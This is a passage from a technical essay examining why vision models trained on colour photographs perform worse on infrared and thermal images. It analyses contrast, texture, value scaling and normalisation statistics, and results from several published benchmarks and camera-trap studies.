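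A unit with the opposite weights would respond instead, and a trained network usually has both kinds. Errors are more likely to start in later layers, which learn what combinations of edges make up a person or a car. Clothes come in all shades, so a detector has probably learned to recognise people both darker and paler than the background. Other contrasts vary much less in daylight. Leaves are nearly always darker than a bright sky, and a network trained on colour images is unlikely to learn what a pale hedge looks like.

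Thermal images change contrast more drastically. Exposed skin is often the brightest thing in a cool scene, and a windscreen appears as a flat panel showing the temperature of the glass and some reflections. The driver behind it doesn't appear in the image, so even a better model couldn't detect him from it.

*Unsupervised Image-generation Enhanced Adaptation for Object Detection in Thermal images* (2020) reports reversed contrast in artificial thermal images that a network made from colour photographs. The general style was right, but people came out dark, while in the real thermal images they were bright. The paper argues that a detector trained only on these artificial images will miss people with the opposite brightness, so it adds inverted copies to the training set. The prediction seems sensible, although it concerns a detector trained on imitation thermal images rather than on colour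 photographs.

Inverting the grey levels can't turn a thermal image into a photograph. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) lists properties of infrared images that are largely absent from colour ones: heat from engines, thermal reflections, the different rates at which materials lose heat, and traces of earlier weather. Two identical parked cars can look different because one has just arrived. A person may appear darker than sun-heated asphalt in the afternoon but brighter than it after midnight, so no fixed conversion of grey levels handles both cases.

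### Missing fine texture

Much of the fine detail in a photograph, such as the pattern on a coat, the grain of a plank or the print on a sign, comes from differences in how surfaces reflect light. These patterns can disappear in a thermal image. Detail is also lost because heat spreads through the material, blurring small differences in temperature, and because thermal cameras often have far fewer pixels than colour cameras. A model that recognises objects mainly by texture should therefore have more trouble with thermal images than one that relies on outlines.

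Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *UNIP*, looked for this effect by comparing methods of pre-training, the stage in which a network learns general visual features before it learns a particular task. They compared six methods, all of which used ImageNet photographs and the same kind of network, a vision transformer. It cuts the image into patches, here 16 × 16 pixels, and uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from different patches. The methods fall into three groups:

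- DeiT and DeiT III learn to classify labelled photographs.
- DINO and iBOT learn without labels, mainly by producing similar features for different views of the same photograph.
- MAE and CrossMAE hide some of the patches and learn to reconstruct them.

The researchers then trained each network to segment infrared images from three datasets. SODA has indoor and outdoor scenes, SCUT-Seg has driving scenes at night, and MFNet has driving scenes recorded by a thermal and a colour camera together. They copied the single infrared channel to make three input channels. In the main test they fine-tuned all the weights for 100 passes through the training data. In a second test, called linear probing, they froze the pre-trained network and trained only a simple final layer.

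Among small models, the reconstruction methods did clearly worse. After fine-tuning, MAE, one of these methods, averaged an mIoU of 55.39% over the three infrared datasets, compared with 62.09% for iBOT. The gap almost closed for large models, with MAE at 64.35% and iBOT at 64.97%. ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict infrared performance. Across the pre-training methods, its correlation with the infrared score was 0.78 for small models but −0.66 for large ones.

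The paired images in MFNet give the most direct comparison between modalities. For three medium-sized models, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned and tested one copy on the colour images and another on the thermal images:

| Pre-training | mIoU on colour (%) | mIoU on thermal (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT (classifying) | 57.07 | 48.59 | 8.48 |
| DINO (matching views) | 55.20 | 48.54 | 6.66 |
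| MAE (reconstructing) | 57.29 | 46.78 | 10.51 |

MAE ranked first on ADE20K, a large collection of ordinary colour photographs, but last on the thermal datasets SODA and SCUT-Seg. Zhang and colleagues argue that this reversal happens because reconstructing hidden patches encourages a network to learn fine surface textures, which are scarce in infrared images.

The comparison rules out some simpler explanations. Both versions of MFNet show the same scenes and have the same number of images, so harder thermal scenes or fewer thermal images don't explain why MAE fell behind. All three models also have the same architecture and size.

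The comparison doesn't isolate texture, because the thermal images also lack colour and have different contrast. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how much each model relies on texture. They took their account of this from Park and colleagues (2023) and illustrated it with maps of the models' attention. MAE also trained for longer, with 1,600 passes through ImageNet compared with 300 for DeiT. CrossMAE, which also reconstructs hidden patches, reached 47.85% on the thermal images, closer to DeiT than to MAE. And since each model had already trained on thermal images, the scores don't show how a model trained only on colour images would do with them.

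The models also differed in attention. In the smaller MAE models, each patch attended mostly to its neighbours. The classifying and view-matching models had some layers that attended to both neighbouring patches and the main objects in the picture, which Zhang and colleagues call a hybrid pattern. These layers gave the best segmentation in colour, depth and infrared images. A lack of hybrid attention should therefore have held MAE back on colour too, so it is a poor explanation for the reversal in the table. But it may explain much of the gap between small models.

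*UNIP* trains small networks to copy the hybrid attention maps of a large MAE model. A small network trained this way on ImageNet photographs alone averaged 62.71% on the infrared datasets, compared with 55.39% for the ordinary small MAE. Training on a mixture of 859,375 images, 541,088 of them infrared and the rest photographs converted to greyscale, raised the average to 64.37%. About one point of this gain came from a change to the part of the network that produces the segmentation. Most of the improvement therefore required no infrared images until fine-tuning.

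Researchers also dispute how much ordinary networks rely on texture. A 2019 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues popularized the idea that they rely on it heavily. The experiment used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image, tended to choose the texture, while people chose the shape. Burgert and colleagues object that the added textures also contained pieces of outline and covered both the object and the background.

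In one test, a standard ResNet-50 kept 79.5% of its accuracy when texture was smoothed away, but 27.6% when the picture was cut into a 6 × 6 grid and the pieces were shuffled, which breaks up local shapes. A newer network, ConvNeXtV2, kept 92.5% after smoothing and 64.7% after shuffling. But the smoothing removed only about half of the fine detail by one measure, so thermal images could reduce accuracy further. Networks for aerial images depended much more on texture, which makes sense because fields and housing estates have no characteristic outline. I think missing texture is a likely problem for aerial images and a smaller one for finding people, but it's still unclear what role it plays in MAE's results.

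### Value scaling

A thermal camera often delivers 14-bit readings, called counts, which run from 0 to 16,383. The simplest way to convert them to the 8 bits that most vision models get is linear:

grey level = 255 × (count − low) ÷ (high − low),

where "low" and "high" are the counts that become black and white. The choice of these two numbers can change the picture completely.

Suppose everything in a cool yard gives counts between 7,200 and 7,800, and a person gives 7,700. Full-range scaling sets low to 0 and high to 16,383, so the whole scene falls between grey levels 112 and 121, and the person is hard to distinguish from the ground. Per-frame scaling sets low and high to the lowest and highest counts in each frame, here 7,200 and 7,800. This puts the person near level 212 and gives the scene good contrast.

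Then a lorry drives in with a hot engine that registers 10,200 counts. Per-frame scaling now has to cover 3,000 counts instead of 600, so everything else in the yard is squeezed into levels 0 to 51. The person drops to about level 42, although they haven't moved or cooled down and the sensor hasn't changed. With the ImageNet constants for the red channel, the model's input value for the person goes from about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean to 1.4 below it.

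Software can reduce the problem by ignoring extreme values. If it sets black and white at the 1st and 99th percentiles of the counts, an engine that covers less than 1% of the frame has little effect. Software can also use the same limits for a whole recording, as in *Thermal-NeRF* (2024), a method for building three-dimensional scenes from infrared images, so that a given count has the same grey level in every frame. But with a live camera, the temperature of the hottest object still to appear is unknown, and setting wide limits to allow for it reduces the contrast of everything else.

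In *Thermal Chameleon*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained three object detectors on thermal street scenes with several kinds of scaling. Histogram equalization spreads the counts so the picture uses the grey levels more evenly. Their method, TCNet, converts counts to temperatures and learns a scaling for the task. The table gives AP50 in percent.

| Scaling | RetinaNet | YOLOX | Sparse R-CNN |
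|---|---|---|---|
| Full range | 37.4 | 63.3 | 24.9 |
| Per frame | 49.2 | 81.6 | 63.0 |
| Clipped at 1st and 99th percentiles | 45.8 | 75.4 | 61.8 |
| Histogram equalization | 46.0 | 64.9 | 62.5 |
| TCNet | 53.3 | 83.8 | 70.5 |

Full-range scaling was the worst for all three, as the example suggests. But per-frame scaling did better than clipping, so hot objects can't have been a decisive problem in these scenes. On thermal images the detectors hadn't trained on, from a Korean suburb, RetinaNet scored 35.6% with per-frame scaling and 57.4% with clipping, while Sparse R-CNN scored 64.0% with per-frame scaling and 45.4% with clipping. These results make it hard to recommend either method for every system.

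These detectors were trained and tested with the same scaling. Their scores show that scaling matters even then, but not what happens when it changes after training. *Generalization ability of region proposal networks for multispectral person detection* (2019) comes closer to testing this. It used two thermal datasets with very different distributions of pixel values, and adjusting one to match the other improved person detection. Lee and colleagues point out that thermal cameras also differ in their offsets and calibration, so the same temperature can produce different counts.

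### Stored normalisation statistics

Many convolutional networks contain layers that rescale activations, the numbers passed from one layer to the next. The usual method is batch normalisation. For each channel of a layer, it calculates

output = γ × (x − μ) ÷ σ + β,

where x is the activation, μ a mean and σ a standard deviation. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β. (The full formula also includes a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) During training, μ and σ come from the current batch of images. In use there may be only one image at a time, so the layer applies running averages stored during training. After training on colour photographs, those averages describe colour photographs.

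Suppose a normalization layer has stored a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for one channel, with γ = 1 and β = 0. On familiar images, the channel's output centres on 0, and a ReLU after it passes roughly half of the values. On infrared images, the activations have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so the output centres on (0.8 − 2.0) ÷ 0.5 = −2.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. Only an activation more than six standard deviations above the infrared mean would get past the ReLU. The ReLU therefore outputs zero for almost every value, even if the channel's activations still differ between a person and a wall.

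Poor scaling can produce this kind of shift. In the yard with the hot engine, the difference in grey level between the person and the ground fell to a fifth of its earlier value. The output of a simple edge filter also falls to a fifth, and stored statistics don't restore it. A different β could still keep the unit active. With β = 3, for example, the output would centre on 0.6. A network also has many channels, so one silent unit may not matter. Even if many channels fail, the model's confidence may stay high.

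Yang and colleagues measured such shifts in their farmland networks. For one channel, let a and b be the standard deviations of its activations on the two modalities, and d the difference between the means. Treating both distributions as bell curves, they calculated

divergence = (a² + d²) ÷ 2b² + (b² + d²) ÷ 2a² − 1,

which is 0 for identical distributions and about 23 for the numbers in the illustration. They then averaged this over the channels of each layer. A network that partly normalises each image by its own mean and standard deviation had a lower divergence in most layers. With all four channels as input, it also segmented slightly better, at 50.35% mIoU compared with 48.72%. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't proved that the lower divergence caused the improvement.

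Li, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Distribution Gap of Visible-Infrared Person Re-identification with Modality Batch Normalization*, studied networks that match pictures of the same person from colour and infrared cameras. When a batch contained both modalities, their means and standard deviations differed considerably. Normalizing each modality with its own statistics, while sharing the learned scale γ and shift β, raised the share of searches with a correct first match from 51.0% to 56.1%. On a second, smaller dataset, the gain was only about half a percentage point when searching from visible to infrared. Because these networks had trained on both modalities, the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy a network trained only on colour images loses by keeping its old statistics.

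Replacing the stored values with statistics from the new images can improve accuracy, but small batches give unreliable estimates and can reduce it, as experiments in *DELTA* (2023) show. Vision transformers usually normalise with statistics calculated from the current input, so stored values are mainly a problem for convolutional networks. The fixed ImageNet constants applied to the input affect both kinds of network.

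### When shape and layout are enough

A good objection is that models should cope fairly well with a new sensor if they rely mostly on shape, as Burgert and colleagues found for everyday photographs. A person in infrared still has a head above the shoulders and stands on the ground, and the road is still at the bottom of the frame.

Pre-training results support part of this objection. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, medium-sized networks that started from random weights averaged 39.14% on the infrared datasets, while those first trained on ImageNet photographs reached between 60.94% and 63.80%. Much of what a network learns from colour photographs is evidently useful in infrared, at least after fine-tuning.

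Maheshwari, Karhade and colleagues (2026) use the same idea in *AnyThermal*. They start with two copies of DINOv2, a network pre-trained on photographs, and train one so that its summary of a thermal image resembles the other's summary of the matching colour image. They compare summaries of the whole image because these reflect its meaning more than low-level cues such as colour. They retrain the network because, they say, networks trained only on colour images miss cues specific to thermal ones.

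Shape should help most when the classes have distinctive outlines and the objects are large enough to show them, as in detecting a nearby pedestrian, counting cars or separating the road from buildings. It can't help with reading colours or matching people by the colour of their clothes, and it should help much less with identifying crops, tissue or materials. On the farmland images, for example, the colour-trained network lost three fifths of its score even though the fields had the same shapes and layout in both modalities.

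Even when the object is a person, the outline helps only if it is visible. A pedestrian ten pixels high shows very little shape. In near infrared, a jacket can be as bright as the wall behind it, and in a thermal image on a warm evening, a person's clothes can be the same temperature as the ground. The yard detector therefore has a reasonable chance of finding someone who walks across open concrete under the infrared lamps, but a much smaller chance of finding someone half hidden by a bright hedge.

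## How much performance is lost on infrared and thermal images

Measuring how much performance a model loses on a new modality requires running the same model, unchanged, on visible-light and infrared images of the same scenes and scoring both sets against the same labels. The farmland test by Yang, Yu and colleagues did this for near infrared. Several other benchmarks measure something slightly different, and it's easy to mistake their numbers for losses.

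### Finding people and cars in thermal images

*WiSE-OD* (Medeiros, Belal and colleagues, 2025) tested three standard detectors, Faster R-CNN, FCOS and RetinaNet, on thermal images from two datasets. LLVIP consists of surveillance images with boxes around pedestrians. FLIR comes from a camera on the front of a car and has boxes around people, cars, bicycles and dogs. The paper first tested each detector with weights trained on COCO, a large collection of colour photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. It then tested each one again after fine-tuning on thermal training images from the same dataset as the test images. The table gives AP50 on a scale from 0 to 100.

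| Detector | Test images | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | LLVIP | 71.21 | 93.68 | 22.47 |
| Faster R-CNN | FLIR | 65.52 | 77.57 | 12.05 |
| FCOS | FLIR | 59.90 | 71.78 | 11.88 |
| RetinaNet | FLIR | 58.46 | 73.38 | 14.92 |

It's tempting to conclude that Faster R-CNN loses 22 points when it moves from colour to thermal. But both of its LLVIP scores come from thermal images, so the difference is what the detector gained from extra training. These are two separate quantities:

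fall = score on visible images − zero-shot score on infrared images

gain = fine-tuned score on infrared images − zero-shot score on infrared images

If Faster R-CNN scored 75 on the visible-light versions of the LLVIP test images, the fall would be 3.79 points. If it scored 95, the fall would be 23.79 points. The gain would be 22.47 points in both cases.

The results show that the gain from fine-tuning is a poor measure of the fall in performance. Faster R-CNN starts almost 6 points lower on FLIR than on LLVIP but gains only about half as much. The size of the gain probably depends a lot on the training set. LLVIP has nearly three times as many training images as FLIR and only one class. A detector fine-tuned on it can also learn things unrelated to infrared, such as how large pedestrians usually look from these cameras and how tightly the annotators draw their boxes. Fine-tuning a second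 copy of the detector on the visible-light training images would show how much it gains from this alone.

Medeiros and colleagues also froze the backbone of Faster R-CNN, the large part of the network that extracts features, and trained only the final layers, which turn these features into boxes and labels. This version reached 91.82 on LLVIP, so training the final layers alone achieved 92% of the full gain. The features that the detector had learned from colour photographs were evidently good enough to find most of these pedestrians. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights scored even higher than 93.68.

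*WiSE-OD* doesn't give the detectors' scores on visible-light images, although both datasets pair every thermal image with a visible-light one. Scores on LLVIP's visible images wouldn't fully show the loss from switching to thermal, because the dataset was collected for low-light vision. If a detector scored equally badly on a dark colour image and its thermal partner, the measured loss would be zero, even if the same detector worked far better by day. To isolate the effect of the modality, the visible images should be well lit.

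AP50 also depends on the order of the detector's confidence values and not on their size. Suppose the detector gives every real person a confidence of 0.9 in colour but only 0.4 in infrared, and every false alarm 0.3 in both. AP50 is perfect both times, because all the people rank above all the false alarms. But if the system in the loading yard only shows boxes with a confidence above 0.5, the guard sees no boxes at all in infrared. A team that has only an AP50 for the new sensor therefore doesn't know how many people its system will miss at the threshold it uses.

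### The same landscapes in colour, greyscale and thermal

Lee, Anderson and colleagues (2024) compared colour and thermal images directly in *Caltech Aerial RGB-Thermal Dataset in the Wild*. They flew a drone with a colour camera and a thermal camera over rivers, lakes and coasts in three parts of the United States, and recorded more scenes on foot. Annotators labelled 4,195 thermal images with ten classes, including water, trees, roads and bare ground. The cameras sat side by side on a rigid mount, so the researchers could align each thermal image with a colour image of the same view.

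The researchers tested three models on these aligned pairs, all of which can segment an image from a list of class names without further training. They also tested the models on two altered versions of the colour images, one in greyscale and one with shifted colours (colour jitter). The scores are mIoU, from 0 to 1.

| Model | Colour | Colour jitter | Greyscale | Thermal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded SAM | 0.380 | 0.361 | 0.351 | 0.193 |
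| OV-Seg | 0.362 | 0.365 | 0.340 | 0.217 |
| ODISE | 0.504 | 0.486 | 0.450 | 0.232 |

The models scored 40% to 54% lower on thermal images than on colour images. Scores fell by 0.022 to 0.054 from colour to greyscale, and by a further 0.123 to 0.218 from greyscale to thermal. (The paper gives the gap between thermal and every visible version as 0.13 or more, which is slightly too high for OV-Seg in greyscale.) The missing colour therefore accounts for only 15% to 20% of the drop. Burgert and colleagues similarly found that networks kept most of their accuracy on greyscale versions of everyday photographs.

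The rest of the drop must come from other differences between greyscale photographs and thermal images. This experiment can't separate them, since contrast, fine texture, value scaling and sharpness all change at once. The thermal camera had 640 × 512 pixels, and the researchers fitted its images to the colour camera's 960 × 600 frame. The greyscale images kept the colour camera's full resolution, so some of the loss may be due to lower resolution rather than to thermal imaging itself.

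Missing information is unlikely to explain most of the loss. Lee and colleagues trained one network on the colour images and another of the same design on the thermal images. The first scored 0.670 and the second 0.661. As with the farmland images, the new modality contained nearly all the information the task needed.

A further test with Segment Anything (SAM) hints at where the models go wrong. SAM divides an image into regions without naming them. The researchers took its regions in the colour image as the reference and measured how well its regions in the other versions matched them, using average precision, this time averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Agreement was 0.800 with colour jitter, 0.538 in greyscale and 0.018 in thermal.

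The last figure measures how much SAM's output changed, not whether it was wrong. To test accuracy, the researchers gave each region the true class that was most common inside it and scored the result against the human labels. SAM's regions scored 0.704 in colour and 0.653 in thermal. Although SAM had divided the image differently, its regions evidently still followed real boundaries, such as those between water and trees, quite well. The three models that also have to name the classes lost much more, which suggests that naming suffers more than finding edges. However, this method inflates the score of a model that cuts an image into too many pieces. If every region were a single pixel, each would get its correct class and the score would be perfect.

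The zero-shot tests left out people and vehicles, the classes that matter most in the loading yard, because including these rare classes made the scores of the two modalities nearly the same. The two networks trained on one modality each were tested on people, and both scored 0.000. The comparison is therefore good evidence about landscapes seen from the air, but it doesn't show how many pedestrians a detector will miss. The models tested are also old by now.

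### Changing the hour can cost as much as changing the sensor

Even a model trained on thermal images can fail on other thermal images from the same camera. In another part of the Caltech work, Lee and colleagues trained a small network, EfficientViT-B0, on thermal images taken between 10 a.m. and 5 p.m. It scored 0.777 on other images from those hours, 0.242 on images from around sunrise and 0.193 on images from night.

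The network performed especially poorly on water. Land warms and cools faster than a lake, so the lake may be darker than its banks in an afternoon thermal image and brighter than them at night. This reversal doesn't happen in colour photographs, where the lake gets darker at night along with everything else. A network trained only on afternoon thermal images can learn to treat dark, flat areas as water.

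Changing location had a similar effect. A network trained on thermal images from California scored 0.666 there, but 0.193 in Kentucky and 0.084 in North Carolina. After training on images from all three states, it scored 0.648, 0.587 and 0.525 respectively. So the low scores in Kentucky and North Carolina came mainly from a lack of training images from those states.

These drops are larger than those of the zero-shot models going from colour to thermal, but the comparison is rough because the networks and class lists differ. The scores under familiar conditions are probably also too high. The researchers took one image every 3 seconds while the drone was moving and split the daytime images randomly into training and test sets, so a test image could show almost the same view as a training image. This similarity is unlikely to explain all of a drop of more than 0.5, but it may explain part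 of it.

Fine-tuning on one set of thermal images is therefore not enough when a thermal camera replaces a colour one. If the yard owner collects all the training images on one sunny afternoon, the detector may learn that people are darker than the asphalt, which is no longer true by midnight. A test set from the same afternoon would not reveal the problem.

### Does broad pre-training remove the problem?

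Larger models might handle a new modality because they learn from huge collections of web images, which probably include black-and-white photographs, X-rays and a few thermal pictures. The Caltech results give some support for this. DINOv2, a network pre-trained on a very broad set of photographs, scored about 0.7 on the thermal images with its weights frozen and only a small segmentation component trained on top. The best network in that comparison, with all its weights trained, scored 0.725. But DINOv2 still needed labelled thermal images to train the small component. A vision-language model gets no such training when a user shows it a thermal image and asks a question.

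*RGB-Th-Bench* (Moshtaghi, Khajavi and Pajarinen, 2025) tested 19 vision-language models on 29 pairs of colour and thermal images, most of them from homes and industrial sites. Each pair has 56 yes/no questions. Half come with the colour image alone and are about things like whether a red tank is connected to a grey one. The other half come with both images and are about heat, such as whether the copper pipes are hotter than the red tank. Each group of four questions tests one skill, and under the strict score a model passes a group only if it gets all four answers right. Guessing would give 50% on individual questions and 6.25% on the strict score.

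| Model | Colour questions (%) | Strict (%) | Thermal questions (%) | Strict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.11 | 56.16 | 60.85 | 13.79 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 81.16 | 46.31 | 62.20 | 9.85 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 79.68 | 46.31 | 63.08 | 8.37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.62 | 37.44 | 67.26 | 17.24 |

Eighteen of the 19 models scored lower on the thermal questions than on the colour questions. The exception, Chameleon-7B, often gave neither a yes nor a no and scored below chance on both. GPT-4o had the best score on the colour questions but scored 23 points lower on the thermal ones. It refused to answer 28 questions, which counted as mistakes. These refusals would explain only 3.4 points of the drop even if all 28 had been thermal questions that it would otherwise have got right.

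GPT-4o's strict score on the thermal questions is especially poor. It passed 13.79% of the groups of four questions, about the same as the 13.7% (0.6085⁴) expected from a model that answers each question correctly with probability 0.6085, independently of the others. So its correct answers were hardly more concentrated in particular skills or scenes than they would be by chance. In one example, it accepted three different colour sequences as the correct order from cold to hot, though at most one of them could be right.

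The 23-point difference can't be attributed to the thermal modality alone, because the two groups contain different questions. Finding an insulation fault from a heat pattern may be harder than counting tanks, however well the model perceives the images. The thermal questions also require the model to match objects between two images. Moshtaghi and colleagues point out that a model can't say whether the red tank is hot if it can't find the red tank in the colour image. And with only 29 image pairs, a few unusual scenes could shift the scores noticeably, even though each score is based on 812 questions.

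*ThermEval* (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much larger benchmark, separates the skills more clearly. It tests 25 models on about 55,000 questions about thermal images. Some questions use images from FLIR and LLVIP. For others, the researchers took more than a thousand new thermal images of 35 volunteers and recorded a temperature for every pixel, which let them check the models' answers in degrees.

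Most models could easily tell a thermal image from a colour image, with accuracies between 0.95 and 1.00 for the better ones, but this didn't mean they could read the thermal image. MiniCPM-V 2.6 and the 8-billion-weight version of InternVL 3 were very good at recognising thermal images, yet when asked for the temperature of a body part, they sometimes gave a fixed answer such as 37°C. That is a sensible guess for the inside of a healthy body, but a thermal camera measures the surface, and a nose or a shirt is usually cooler.

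Besides relying on what people usually say about body temperature, both models misread the colour bar, the scale beside the image that shows which colour stands for which temperature. InternVL 3 sometimes turned 33.5 into 335, and MiniCPM-V sometimes added 200 to the correct value. A model can't convert colours into degrees if it gets the numbers on the scale wrong, so their average errors for body parts, 7.36°C and 6.29°C, probably mix several kinds of failure.

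The next table compares people with three models. Qwen2.5-VL appears twice, before and after Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned it for these tasks.

| Task | People | Gemini 3 Pro | InternVL 3 (38B) | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-VL, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two people's temperatures (accuracy) | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Ranking one person's body parts (accuracy) | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
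| Temperature at a marked point (mean error, °C) | 2.73 | 1.86 | 3.63 | 2.88 | 1.55 |
| Temperature of a body part (mean error, °C) | 2.04 | 1.47 | 1.51 | 2.14 | 1.03 |
| Counting people, FLIR (mean error) | 1.73 | – | 2.93 | 3.55 | 1.85 |
| Counting people, LLVIP (mean error) | 0.30 | – | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.55 |

Gemini 3 Pro estimated temperatures better than people did, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that current models consistently fail at temperature estimation, regardless of scale. The conclusion fits most of the open models better. But a small error in degrees is limited evidence of understanding, because a model can achieve it without using the image. If the true temperatures of faces and chests lie between 31 and 37°C, for example, a model that always answers 34°C is never wrong by more than 3°C.

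Comparing two people is a better test, because knowing typical body temperatures doesn't help anyone decide which of two foreheads is warmer. With very few exceptions, the open models scored between 0.37 and 0.61 on this task, where guessing gives 0.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.74, clearly above chance but 10 points below people. Newer models may have closed this gap.

Adding a short explanation of thermal images to the prompt improved Qwen2.5-VL's recognition of the thermal images in FLIR from 0.71 to 0.96, but made its temperature estimates worse. Its error rose from 2.91 to 3.22°C for a body part and from 3.65 to 4.22°C at given coordinates. Fine-tuning helped far more, as the table shows, although Shrivastava and colleagues consider the remaining errors of 1 to 2°C too large for fever screening.

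For the loading yard, counting people matters more than estimating their temperature. On LLVIP, the best general model was off by about half a person per image, compared with 0.30 for human volunteers. On FLIR, where crowds and overlapping figures are more of a problem, humans were off by 1.73 and the models by considerably more. These errors don't show how much performance the models lose on thermal images, because the benchmark has no counts for the same streets in colour. A crowd seen from a moving car may be hard to count in any kind of image.

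A third set of results appears to contradict the other two. In the tests of Thushara and colleagues, who added a thermal branch to Molmo, the unmodified Qwen2.5-VL did better on thermal questions than on colour ones:

| Model | Colour questions (%) | Thermal questions (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.02 | 86.31 | +3.29 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 76.15 | 77.61 | +1.46 |
| Molmo-7B | 88.67 | 81.20 | −7.47 |
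| LLaVA-Next-8B | 89.97 | 78.67 | −11.30 |

Qwen2.5-VL's apparent lack of any loss on thermal images may come from the questions, which differ between colour and thermal even though the images are real, aligned pairs. Thushara and colleagues had GPT-5.1, a language model, propose separate yes/no questions for the colour image, the thermal image and the two together. People then discarded about a fifth of the proposals, for instance because the intended image didn't contain the answer. The thermal questions could therefore be about a warm pedestrian in the dark, but not about the colour of a car. If questions that thermal images can answer are easier on average, a model can score higher on thermal images even though it understands them less well.

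The comparison between models is more trustworthy because all four answered the same questions. If the thermal questions are easier, they should be easier for every model. Qwen2.5-VL gained 3 points and LLaVA-Next lost 11, so Qwen2.5-VL probably handles thermal images better relative to its ability on colour images. *RGB-Th-Bench* supports this. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 8 points lower on its thermal questions, while InternVL2.5-8B and the same LLaVA-Next model scored about 17 and 19 points lower. Training data may be the reason, but neither study tested that.

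Molmo can also be compared fairly with and without the added thermal branch, since the questions and the language model stay the same. The branch raised its score on thermal images alone from 81.20% to 82.23%, a small gain for a component trained on thermal images. On questions that came with both images, it raised the score from 75.79% to 88.96%. The original Molmo apparently had more difficulty combining two pictures of the same scene than interpreting the thermal image.

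These three benchmarks give good reason to doubt that a vision-language model understands a thermal image just because it can recognise one. None of them tests the same model on the same question with both the colour and thermal images, so they can't measure how large the loss is. Such a test wouldn't be difficult to make, because a question like "How many people are there?" has the same answer for both images in an aligned pair, as long as everyone is visible in both.

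### When the new sensor records more

At night or in fog, a detector can lose more performance on visible-light images than on infrared ones. Suppose it finds 90 of 100 cars in colour images on a clear day, 40 in colour images in thick fog, and 60 in infrared images in the same fog. The infrared camera helps in the fog, even though the detector still finds 30 fewer cars than it does in colour images on a clear day.

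Mehra, Riffard and colleagues look for this kind of benefit from short-wave infrared in fog and rain. Their detector was not trained on short-wave infrared images, so any advantage over the colour camera would have to come from what the sensor records in bad weather. Such an advantage would not rule out harm from the unfamiliar images, because fine-tuning might improve the detector further. Short-wave infrared is also mainly reflected light, so success with it is weak evidence about thermal images. Their scores can't be compared with those from *WiSE-OD*, because they count a detection as correct at a smaller overlap than AP50 requires.

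Thushara and colleagues compare the original Molmo with a version trained with a thermal branch, using a dark scene with a person on a path. The original receives only the colour image and answers that nobody is there. The thermal version receives both images and finds the person. The difference is plausible because the colour image contains almost nothing for a model to work with, but one chosen example can't show how often it occurs.

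The yard owner therefore needs two comparisons. To choose a camera for the night, the fair comparison is between colour at night and infrared at night, and infrared could perform much better even if the detector has never trained on it. To decide how far the guard can rely on the boxes, the owner needs to compare the detector's results at night with its results by day. Even with the better night camera, the detector may miss far more people than it does by day.

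## What has happened when sensors changed in deployed systems

Wildlife researchers already have the yard owner's problem, because their cameras take colour pictures by day and infrared pictures at night, and the same software has to sort both. Breast-screening clinics upgrade their X-ray machines, and Tesla has fitted new colour cameras to its cars, but these changes stay within one modality, since the clinics still record X-rays and the cars still record visible light. The simplest failure would be a model trained only on colour that keeps running after somebody replaces its camera with an infrared one, and none of these three cases is an example of that.

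### Wildlife cameras

A camera trap is a camera on a tree or post that takes pictures when something warm moves in front of it. The motion sensor responds to heat, but the night pictures are near infrared, not thermal. Santoro, Gutiérrez-Zapata and colleagues (2025), in *Essential tools but overlooked bias*, compared three ways of sorting such pictures, using 35 cameras in Doñana National Park in Spain:

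- Volunteers on the website Zooniverse labelled each picture, usually until several of them agreed.
- EfficientNet, a network that the researchers trained themselves, classified the whole picture.
- DeepFaune, an existing program, first found the animal and then classified only that part of the picture.

Three mammal experts labelled the 51,588 reference pictures, 60% of which showed no animal, person or vehicle. Neither model had trained on these pictures. But EfficientNet had trained on 390,208 other wildlife pictures, about 70% of them from the same area, and these almost certainly included infrared ones because camera traps run day and night. The comparison therefore measures how well a model performs on infrared pictures after training on them, which should be an easier test than the yard detector's.

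Santoro and colleagues express the differences between day and night as changes in odds, where a recall of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The volunteers' recall odds at night were about 30% of their daytime odds, which would turn a recall of 90% into 73%. DeepFaune's recall odds fell to 58% of the daytime level, though this could be chance, and EfficientNet's recall didn't change significantly. Both models' precision odds fell to a little under 40% of the daytime level, while the volunteers' precision held up.

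The next table gives the results for recall by class. The day and night comparison averages over all three methods.

| Class | Recall at night compared with day | Recall over all hours |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Odds fell to 12% | Volunteers and DeepFaune ahead of EfficientNet |
| Red fox | Odds fell to 45% | DeepFaune ahead of both others |
| Deer, wild boar | No significant change | No significant difference reported |
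| Rabbits and hares | Too few by day to compare | EfficientNet ahead of both others |
| Badger | Too few by day to compare | Both models ahead of the volunteers |
| People and vehicles | Too few at night to compare | No significant difference reported |

The volunteers missed more badgers than the models did, but their badger labels were much more likely to be right. The same was true for rabbits and hares when the volunteers were compared with EfficientNet.

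Most of the models' loss of precision at night came from the "empty" label, for which the odds of being correct fell to a tenth. A wrong "empty" label means a missed animal, but precision also depends on how many pictures are empty. Suppose a model labels 95% of empty pictures correctly and 5% of animal pictures as empty. With 800 empty and 200 animal pictures, it labels 770 as empty and is right about 760, a precision of 99%. With 300 empty and 700 animal pictures, it labels 320 as empty and is right about 285, a precision of 89%, though it is no worse at recognising animals. This change in the share of empty pictures is called label shift, and it may have contributed to the drop in Doñana if a larger share of the night pictures had animals in them.

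### Infrared, darkness or different animals?

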